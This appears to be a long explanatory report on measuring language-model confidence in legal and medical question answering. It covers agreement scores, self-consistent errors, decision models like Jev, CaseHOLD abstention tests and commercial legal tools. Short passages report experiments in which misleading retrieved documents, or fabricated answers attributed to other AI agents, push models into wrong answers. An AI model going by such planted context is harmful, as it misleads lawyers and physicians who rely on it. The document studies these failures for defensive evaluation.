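A lawyer or physician reading a single answer needs to know how well agreement among samples separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reasons is right more often, but its agreement is a slightly poorer guide to when it is wrong. On the four problem sets other than MATH-500, reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.87 to 0.81 in the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 in the larger one. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by other confidence signals, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model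 and problem set was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a *self-consistent error* in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 15 random samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

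Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether confidence signals could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

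| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition. The entropy of these errors is about as low as it can be, and right answers can hardly score better. The next two rows are more worrying because those signals don't depend on comparing samples, yet both still got worse.

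Their remedy, in the last row, uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is wrong. One probe reads the model that wrote the answer, and another reads a second model as it processes the question and that answer. The method then takes a weighted average of the two scores. This works because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's.

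The method needs questions with known answers to train the probes, and access to the internal activity of both models. A hospital running open models could use it, but a law firm that buys answers from a commercial service usually could not.

Later models also repeat mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet. Three further samples all supported the original wrong answer for four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Sonnet errors. One repeated mistake was about the origin of the ambulance.

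### How post-training fixes errors in place

One cause may be *post-training*, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put about 22,000 factual questions to five open models before and after this stage. They counted an error as confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, give the share of all confident answers that were wrong.

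| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share wrong before | Share wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the original models. Some of the increase came from the prompts' chat format. Huang and colleagues also tested three of the models without that format, and the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals.

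Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and 68.4% of the errors came back identical every time. Majority voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of the confident errors in one Llama model. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it, where 0.5 is chance. That drop to near chance does not occur in all post-trained models. GPT-4 is post-trained, and its agreement scores distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses well above chance in tests by Savage and colleagues. Many of Huang and colleagues' questions were about obscure people and places, where a model is more likely to invent an answer.

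They blame a common form of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable than the other. The training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two probabilities, even when the model has learned nothing about the fact itself. Capping the gap reduced confident errors by 35% when they trained a model on the same data eight times, but by only 2.4% after a single pass. Only developers can make this change, so a hospital or law firm is limited to changing what the samples have in common.

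### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing the question removes the shared wording. If an unusual phrase is causing the error, the new wording may produce a different answer, which would lower the agreement score.

Yu and colleagues tested this by giving each of eight samples its own prompt template, such as one that asked for algebra and another that asked for an estimate. The correlation between samples fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and task, by an average of 16%. In the worked example, a fall of that size would lower r from 0.785 to 0.66, and five samples would be worth 1.4 independent ones instead of 1.2. Voting accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. In the worst of the five combinations where the correlation did not fall, a very small model was guessing between two options, and the new templates pushed most of its answers towards B.

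Rephrasing a question is more useful for showing uncertainty than for correcting answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that spreading samples over paraphrases and raising the temperature both improved calibration, but only raising the temperature lowered accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about pathology slides changed between 8% and 23% of their answers when the question was reworded, with no detectable change in accuracy. A pathologist who saw five matching answers to one wording would have had no sign that rewording the question could change the answer.

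Rewording the prompt does not correct a false rule that the model learned in training. In Ding's audit, many of GPT-4.1's confident errors recurred regardless of who wrote the prompt.

### Changing the evidence

All the samples are also based on the same case notes, image or documents, so one misleading detail can affect every answer. Changing that material removes this shared dependence. For example, a physician could delete the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis from the notes and run the model again. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on that suspicion and not on the patient's symptoms. Byun and colleagues tried a version of this test by altering images.

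The test can also show that an answer hardly depends on the evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical evidence with the treatment's name replaced by a nonsense word, another medical term, a non-medical term or a toxic substance. Among the models whose token probabilities were available, the median probability of the chosen answer stayed above 0.9 and was nearly the same for every type of replacement. If a confidence score stays the same when a toxic substance replaces the treatment, a physician cannot use it to judge whether the evidence supports the answer.

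Conversely, a change in the prompt can overturn right answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports a test using 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 runs. The researchers then gave the model made-up answers, attributed to other AI agents, that all supported the same wrong option, and its accuracy fell to 33.8%. An answer that changes under this kind of pressure may still have been right. Removing or altering a relevant fact is a fairer test than adding a false one, but someone who understands the case has to decide which facts should matter.

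### Asking a different model

Sampling from a different model avoids the shared weights, along with any errors peculiar to one company's training. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. If one model always answers "1912" while two others answer "1908" and "1915", the first model's samples all agree, but comparing them with the other models' answers reveals the disagreement.

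One study compared two samples from each of five open models with ten samples from a single model, keeping the total number of samples equal. The combined score ranked right and wrong answers better on average in all ten sets of tasks, raising AUROC by up to 0.15. On short factual questions, comparison with other models raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even among the 5% of answers with the most self-agreement, the wrong ones differed from other models' answers significantly more than the right ones did.

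The method assumes that models tend to agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. It helped less with summaries, where many different texts can be correct. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data may make the same errors.

A second model is less useful the more false rules it shares with the first. In the worked example, suppose we take 50 samples, enough to eliminate the coin tosses, and the second model is right wherever the first has learned the correct rule. If the second model has learned a tenth of the first model's false rules, answers on which both agree are right 98% of the time, up from 82% with the first model alone. If it has learned half of them, the figure is 90%.

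Different models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models with the majority view of 100 human annotators on how pairs of sentences relate. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes, though some of their shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to produce share-trading signals and found an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. Share prices are an extreme case, because models with similar information tend to make the same guess about an outcome that nobody can know. Diagnosing a patient from an incomplete record may be more like predicting share prices than answering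 a trivia question.

### Looking up the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation fills gaps and corrects mistakes in what the model learned in training. Software searches a database and adds the documents it finds to the prompt. A lawyer's tool can then use the correct limitation period even if Parliament changed it after the model's training ended. Resampling could not supply the new period.

Retrieval also adds a new shared cause of error, because the samples usually all read the same documents. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) took five samples per question from two retrieval systems. All five samples agreed in 42% of the errors made by the system that searched a structured map of facts, and in 59% of the errors made by the one that searched for passages similar in meaning to the question.

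A misleading document can cause a model to answer a question wrongly that it would otherwise get right. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of a set of questions correctly without any documents, but only 42.0% when the prompt included a misleading passage, even with instructions to treat the passage sceptically. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1's confidence in wrong answers rose with the share of misleading documents. When repeated samples use the same misleading document, the agreement score and the stated confidence can therefore both be high for a wrong answer.

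Running a separate search for each sample reduces the risk of shared errors. *CQC-RAG* (2026) rewords the search query several times, so that each version can retrieve different documents, and prefers answers that stay consistent across the versions. Rewording only the final question would leave the same documents in every prompt.

Another option is to check the documents as well as the answers. In the study of the two retrieval systems, these checks flagged most of the errors on which all five samples agreed. But they passed only 7.7% of answers as low-risk, so a lawyer would still have to review more than nine in ten.

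None of these searches can find a document that is not in the database. The search then either returns nothing, so the model relies on what it learned in training, or returns documents on a related point that look relevant. All the samples may agree in either case.

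## Recognising that the right legal authority is missing

When a legal research tool's database lacks the right case, the useful answer is that none of the listed authorities fits. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether ten models would give that answer. Most of them usually picked a wrong authority instead.

The questions came from CaseHOLD, a dataset made from US court opinions. When American judges cite a case, they often add a few words in brackets stating its *holding*, the point of law it decided. Each question leaves out those words and asks which of five holdings the court wrote. The other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

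Demir gave all 5,314 test questions a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 questions kept their right holding.

### One question from the test

In one question, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer to the appellant only in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals decision from 2000. Shortened, the options are:

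- A. The remedy sought under the Fourth Amendment is suppression.
- B. In a case about prison conditions, the remedy must address actual injuries.
- C. A late claim and a late request for a remedy deserve the same treatment.
- D. A retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy.
- E. Rendition (final judgment by the appeal court itself) is the remedy for a lack of evidence.
- F. None of these.

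The correct answer is F, because Demir had taken C from another case. All six text-generating models chose C, probably because it mentions both remedies and lateness. A lawyer who trusted them would have cited *Bernal* for a point from a different case. Comparing answers from several companies' models would have made C look even safer. Three of the four decision models chose F.

### How decision models work

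A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each listed option and writes no text. The startup TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, named the type after "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison preferred the name "decision models" in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026). Demir also tested Perplexity's pplx-decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

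For the *Bernal* question, a decision model might return 0.55 for F, 0.30 for C and 0.15 for the rest combined. It does this in a single call, whereas an agreement score needs many runs to give a similar breakdown.

Jev cannot invent a case that is not on the list, which is the only sense in which Almeida's claim that it "can't" hallucinate is true. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) points out that Jev has to select one of the options even when all of them are wrong, and can decline only if the user has listed an option for that.

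TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and has not published the details. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the goal is for the model's probabilities to be calibrated. Demir cites an open imitation that pursues this goal with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions of a certain kind. If it reports 80%, its average penalty is:

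0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a published method that trains text-generating models to give calibrated confidence alongside their answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, reporting 100% or 60% confidence would raise its average penalty to 0.20, so training pushes it towards 80%. Training that rewards only right answers has no such effect, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as knowledge and admitting doubt gets none.

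Jev also returns a separate "confidence" value, which users can easily mistake for the probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula, in which K is the number of options:

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

If the highest probability is 0.70, the confidence is 0.64 with six options and 0.40 with two. The confidence figure adds no information about whether the answer is right, and a firm that displayed it as the chance of being right would be showing the wrong number.

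### Wrong picks and false abstentions

Demir counted two errors separately. A *wrong pick* is choosing a holding when the right one is missing, and a *false abstention* is choosing "none" when the right one is there.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
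| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| **Text-generating models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to how often a model will pick a wrong holding when the right one is missing. Pplx-decider and Gemini were equally accurate when the right holding was always on the list, but pplx-decider made far more wrong picks when it was not.

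Jev made the fewest wrong picks, partly because it chose "none" so readily. It also did so for more than a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. A fairer comparison holds the rate of these false abstentions fixed. This is possible with a decision model because the user can set how high the probability of "none" must be before the model abstains. When pplx-decider gave its most probable answer, it recognised 43.5% of the missing holdings. Lowering the threshold until its false-abstention rate matched Gemini's 4.2% raised this to 57.7%. Gemini recognised 62.2%, so it was still better at that rate, but it cost about 55 times as much per question. When matched to the false-abstention rate of each of the other five text-generating models, pplx-decider and d1-ultra both recognised more missing holdings than that model.

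A text-generating model's stated confidence gave little warning that the right holding was missing. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no right one, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 in these wrong picks. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Its stated confidence was still somewhat informative, since rejecting every answer below 0.90 substantially reduced its wrong picks. But a lawyer shown "91%" would have had no reason to suspect that the right case was missing.

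### Checking one model with another

A decision model takes little enough compute to check every answer from a text-generating model. Demir tried two kinds of check. With a *veto*, the tool accepts the text-generating model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 in the *Bernal* example, a probability of 0.55 for F would block answer C and send the question to a lawyer. With an *agreement gate*, the tool accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option. The gate needs no threshold, but it also blocks answers when the two models merely choose different holdings.

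Demir set the veto thresholds on 30% of the questions and measured results on the other 3,720, so that the choice of thresholds would not inflate the results. On its own, Gemini cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of these 3,720 questions. In nearly two-thirds of those errors, the right holding was missing from the list, and in the rest Gemini chose another holding even though the right one was listed. Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut wrong citations to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a lawyer checks a question whose right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Adding pplx-decider increased the cost of running Gemini by about 1%.

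The gate cannot stop an error that both models make. If their errors were independent, both would have cited a wrong holding in less than 5% of questions. They cited the same wrong holding in 9.4%, so their errors were correlated, as errors often are across model families. *Jev-ToM* (2026) cites a similar finding for grading text, where Jev and text-generating models share errors, which limits what a tool gains by passing doubtful cases from one to the other.

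A cheaper model paired with a gate can outperform an expensive model used alone. GLM 5.3 Flash, with pplx-decider as its gate, made wrong citations in 12.8% of questions and cost about a ninth as much as Gemini.

Firms that cannot send client material to an outside service need to run a model on their own computers. Demir trained the open model Qwen3-8B to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. Its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and its rates of wrong picks (31.2%) and false abstentions (24.6%) were close to Jev's. Training on the right answers instead produced a more useful model, which made more wrong picks (38.1%) but far fewer false abstentions (7.2%). Copying Jev therefore makes sense mainly for firms that have no questions with known answers.

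### Pricing a wrong citation

Whether the gate is worth its extra reviews depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted check. A wrong citation can reach a filing and lead to court sanctions, while an unnecessary review costs a lawyer the time to look something up. Demir scores each arrangement with:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here k is the number of unnecessary reviews that do as much harm as one wrong citation. The table uses a base of 100 questions. Its last row, added to Demir's comparison, assumes that a lawyer checks every question and makes no mistakes. About 69 of the 100 checks are then unnecessary because the right holding was on the list.

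| Arrangement | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost, k = 1 | Cost, k = 5 | Cost, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with the gate | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| Lawyer checks everything | 0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

At k = 1, both errors count equally and the gate is slightly worse than Gemini alone. The gate becomes the better choice once k passes about 1.1, but above about 6, checking everything by hand is better still. Similarly, in Demir's own results at k = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to review, which brought wrong citations down to about 2% or less.

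The formula leaves out the time spent on reviews that find the holding really is missing, so it understates the total time a lawyer would spend. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations. The right value may differ between a firm's appeal brief and a first motion by someone without a lawyer, so Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should set the ratio, not the vendor. They can do so only if vendors publish both error rates, since accuracy figures weight the two errors equally.

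A firm could also apply the ratio to each answer. If every review costs one unit, accepting an answer without review is worthwhile when k times its chance of being wrong is less than 1. The answer's chance of being correct would then need to be above 80% at k = 5 and above 90% at k = 10.

This rule depends on good calibration. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on invented customer-support tickets, where the penalty for rating a ticket's priority too low was twice that for rating it too high. Taking Jev's top answer each time gave a total penalty of 1,080 units per 10,000 decisions, while using its probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty raised the total to 2,300. Jev was underconfident on these tickets, so the rule often overrode answers that were already right. In a test with phishing emails, where the penalty for a missed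 attack was 20 times that for a false alarm, the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although only about half were phishing. A law firm should therefore test any threshold on its own past questions before relying on it.

### The same test in medicine

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. Jev 1.14 had answered 77.7% of the original questions correctly. On the altered ones, it chose "none of the above" in 66.3% and a wrong answer in about 34%, close to its 30% on CaseHOLD. Even among the questions it had originally answered correctly, it chose a wrong answer in 29% once they were altered.

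Decision models were not clearly better at recognising that the right answer was missing. Qwen3.6-27B, an open text-generating model, did so in 69.0% of cases and Gemma4-31B in 65.9%. Du and colleagues made every model answer immediately, without reasoning, and read the text-generating models' choices from their token probabilities, so their figures are only roughly comparable with Demir's. Of the 23 models and versions they tested, 21 scored lower when the right answer was removed.

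Another test kept the right answer in the list and added an option to abstain. Jev abstained on 4.4% of questions, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose by half a percentage point. On CaseHOLD, Jev had chosen "none" for 26% of the questions with a right answer. Choosing "none of these" is a judgement about the list, while abstaining is a judgement about the model's own reliability. Jev may be more likely to reject the list than to judge itself unreliable.

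*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) also found that Jev rarely handed a question to a stronger model when given the option. It did so in 1.6% of realistic tasks, and in only 3 of the 40 that it got wrong. Yet the highest probability it assigned separated right answers from wrong ones very well on the realistic tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94. A hospital or law firm would do better to set its own threshold on the probabilities than to rely on the model to hand questions over.

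Such a threshold still lets some errors through. In the medical test, the earlier Jev 1.13 gave a probability of exactly 1 to 1,819 answers, of which 102 (5.6%) were wrong. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, then scaling the "yes" probabilities to add up to 1, produced no probabilities of exactly 1. With a threshold of 0.90, this method raised the accuracy of accepted answers from about 80% to between 90% and 97%, depending on the version of Jev, but it accepted far fewer answers. When both methods accepted the same number of answers, a quarter of the total, the gain was at most about two percentage points. For another decision model, D3-27B, separate questions made the selection of answers worse.

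### Confidence without the deciding fact

A missing holding leaves the model with no right option, but a question can also lack the fact needed to choose between the options. Sharma and colleagues tested this by deleting the customer's service tier from their support tickets. Two priority levels then fitted each ticket equally well, so a calibrated model should have given each about 50%. Jev gave the level it ranked higher 89% on average. Demir cites a separate audit, by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, which found that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input has no information relevant to the answer. A legal tool may therefore show a high probability beside an answer even when the passage lacks the information a lawyer would need to choose it.

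The wording of an instruction can also affect accuracy. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points when Sharma and colleagues reworded the rule for setting priority in several ways without changing its meaning. Demir used one instruction throughout, so the error rates on CaseHOLD might change if a vendor phrased the question differently.

The evidence on Jev's calibration is mixed. Porcedda (2026) notes in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* that no public test backed TypeSafe's claim when Jev appeared. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) later tested Jev on 37 public datasets and found that its probabilities for multiple-choice questions were calibrated on those tasks. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev was underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others.

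Even a calibrated probability can mislead when several authorities are right because, as with agreement scores, the total is split among the right options, and the split may be uneven. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three decision models five identical copies of a right option. The gap between the copies' highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. If two cases both support a lawyer's argument, one could have a probability near zero and still be good authority.

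### Gaps that no researcher made

Demir removed the holdings artificially, by replacing them with similarly worded text. The right authority can also be missing because a case has been overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist. An overruled case can fit the passage perfectly, so a model that only compares the holding with the passage cannot detect that the case was overruled.

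Demir also chose the share of missing holdings. With 31% missing, a little over half of Jev's "none" answers were correct. If only 5% were missing and the error rates stayed the same, Jev would answer "none" to about 28 of every 100 questions. The holding would really be missing in only three or four of those 28, so lawyers might soon learn to ignore the warning.

The models may have seen some of the opinions in training. Given only the citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But replacing the case names and citations with invented ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points, so they mostly did not depend on recognising the case. The test covers only US case law, and Demir ran the text-generating models on low reasoning settings. Other settings or access to a search tool might change how often they abstain.

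Munot's data include 153 cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found no violation of any of the ten listed articles of the Convention, so no right answer had to be removed from the options. Offered "none of the above", Jev chose it in 37% of the cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and Liquid AI's d1 in 7%. Without that option, the three models gave their chosen article an average probability of between 0.83 and 0.87, although the court had found no violation of it. Unlike CaseHOLD, where the model matches a holding to a passage, this task requires it to judge the facts of a case. Munot also tested the models on choosing software tools and on finding passages that support an answer. When the wrong options were drawn at random from the same dataset as the question, the models chose "none of the above" at least 93% of the time. They easily recognised that the right answer was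 missing when the alternatives were unrelated to the question, but a lawyer's search usually returns cases that look relevant.

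## Confidence labels in legal research tools and the lawyer's duty to verify

Demir's models chose from a list of holdings, but lawyers more often type an open question into a commercial research tool and get a written answer with citations. In July 2024 the US startup Paxton AI introduced its Confidence Indicator, which graded such answers as low, medium or high confidence.

### How Paxton graded its answers

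Paxton AI's help page *Confidence Indicator* uses a custody dispute as its example. The lawyer first writes only that the matter is serious, concerns custody and is in Pennsylvania and New York City. The tool finds relevant cases but grades its answer low. The grade rises to medium when the lawyer adds that the parents are divorcing, that they spend the summer in one state and the school year in the other, and that the client is the father. The last version drops some of these details, asks what courts in each state consider when deciding custody, and gets a high grade.

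According to Legal Tech Monitor, Paxton said the confidence scores some language models generate are not always a good guide to accuracy. Paxton's own grade took account of the answer's relevance to the context, the evidence provided and the complexity of the query. The company's launch announcement and help page do not give a formula for combining these criteria or accuracy figures for each grade.

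In the custody example, the question improves while the law stays the same, so the grade seems to depend heavily on how well the lawyer asks the question. Above the Law's *AI Feature Embraces Traditional Role Of Asking First-Years To Go Back* (2024) welcomed this, comparing the feature to a senior lawyer who sends a junior back to do more research. A low grade came with tips for a better question, which are useful even if the grade is inaccurate. But a precise question can still get a wrong answer. For example, a lawyer may give the exact date of an injury and ask when the time limit expires, and the tool may still apply the wrong limit.

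Paxton's main help pages from November 2026 do not mention the confidence indicator. According to Paxton AI's *Research in Paxton*, an answer now consists of relevant cases and statutes, a short statement of the rule, an explanation for the jurisdiction and links to the sources.

### What a 94% average leaves open

When Paxton AI launched its confidence indicator, it also reported a benchmark result of 93.82%. The company had drawn 1,600 tasks, 200 of each of eight kinds, from a set of about 750,000 published by Stanford researchers. The tasks included naming the court that heard a case and saying whether a case exists.

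The 93.82% covers only the tasks that the tool answered. Of all 1,600 tasks, it got 83.3% right and 5.3% wrong, and it abstained on the other 11.4%. Abstaining was a correct response to one kind of task, which asked about dissenting opinions that did not exist. The tool abstained on 31% of those tasks, and counting these abstentions as right would raise its overall accuracy to about 87%.

The eight kinds of task were also among the easier ones. The Stanford researchers had designed six kinds of more complex task, but their published file did not include them. Paxton left out three kinds that were in the file, those on quotations, cited precedents and the year a case was overruled. None of the eight resembles a question about custody law in two states.

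Even a benchmark of realistic questions would not have validated the grades, because average accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies with grade. The table shows three hypothetical tools that each answer 940 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| Grade | Answers | Right, tool A | Right, tool B | Right, tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 594 (99%) | 564 (94%) | 552 (92%) |
| Medium | 300 | 276 (92%) | 282 (94%) | 291 (97%) |
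| Low | 100 | 70 (70%) | 94 (94%) | 97 (97%) |
| All | 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 940 (94%) | 940 (94%) |

All three vendors could advertise 94% accuracy, but tool A's grades would help a lawyer find the errors, tool B's would make no difference and tool C's would mislead. A tool could end up like C if it gives high grades to answers to detailed questions, and lawyers ask detailed questions about their hardest problems. Its high-graded answers could then be wrong more often than the rest. A buyer can distinguish the tools only if the vendor publishes accuracy for each grade. Paxton could have sorted its 1,600 marked answers by grade to calculate this.

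### What research tools show in place of a grade

Paxton now attaches coloured badges to the cases it cites. Paxton AI's *Citations and AI Citator* explains that a red badge means a later court has overturned or vacated the decision at least in part, or has recognised that another court overturned it. A yellow badge means a later court has narrowed or questioned the decision, or declined to apply it to different facts. A case gets no badge if the software finds neither kind of treatment, but Paxton warns users that a missing badge does not prove the case is still good law.

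The two largest legal research companies offer similar checks. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has long marked cases with its KeyCite flags, and LexisNexis checks citations with its Shepard's service. Both services assess the cited case, not the answer that cites it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented the test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool linked to a case that described *Casey* but had not itself been overturned, so a lawyer who checked only whether the linked case had been overturned would have missed the error. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Advantage features* describes a flag for points of law that rely on a decision that is no longer valid.

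A newer kind of check compares the answer with its sources. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — June 2026 Releases* (2026) announced Deep Research Verify for Westlaw users in the UK. The tool checks whether each cited authority supports the statement it is cited for, highlights the relevant passage and flags possible mischaracterisations. This comes closer to what a lawyer needs to know, but an answer can describe every cited case correctly and still miss the deciding one. Demir's experiment deliberately created this kind of omission.

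*Use Deep Research*, Thomson Reuters' guide to Westlaw's most thorough AI research tool, warns that lawyers should never advise a client or write a brief from one of the tool's reports without further research. The warning is sound, but it applies equally to every report, so it cannot help a lawyer decide which one to check first. The guide does not describe any confidence score.

### Error rates of commercial tools

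In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested how often commercial tools were wrong. They assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools had failed. They then put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

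Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 42%. The other Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searched a smaller library and gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%.

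LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked about the notable opinions of a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules about the legal effect of missing a deadline. Magesh and colleagues consider false claims that cite real sources more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice the error.

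These rates describe the tools as they were in May 2024, and the vendors have changed the tools considerably since. In a July 2025 test by Vals AI, summarised by LLRX, three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) scored between 78% and 81%, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and a comparison group of lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy was 14 points lower on questions that required surveying the law in many states. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis declined to take part, according to Vaquill AI, a competitor of both, so the test does not show how much their products had improved.

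The most important measure is how many errors remain after a person has worked on the answer. LLRX also describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that searches a legal database, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not search, wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. Both AI groups worked much faster than students without AI.

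### The same legal question asked twenty times

A vendor without a grading method could base its confidence labels on how consistently a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this consistency in general-purpose models on hard legal questions. They used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had probably seen the original opinions in training.

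Three models then chose which party should win. Each answered every question 20 times, at a temperature of zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Answers still vary somewhat at this setting, possibly because a provider's computers do not always do the arithmetic in the same order. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same, meaning an agreement score below 1.0.

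| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
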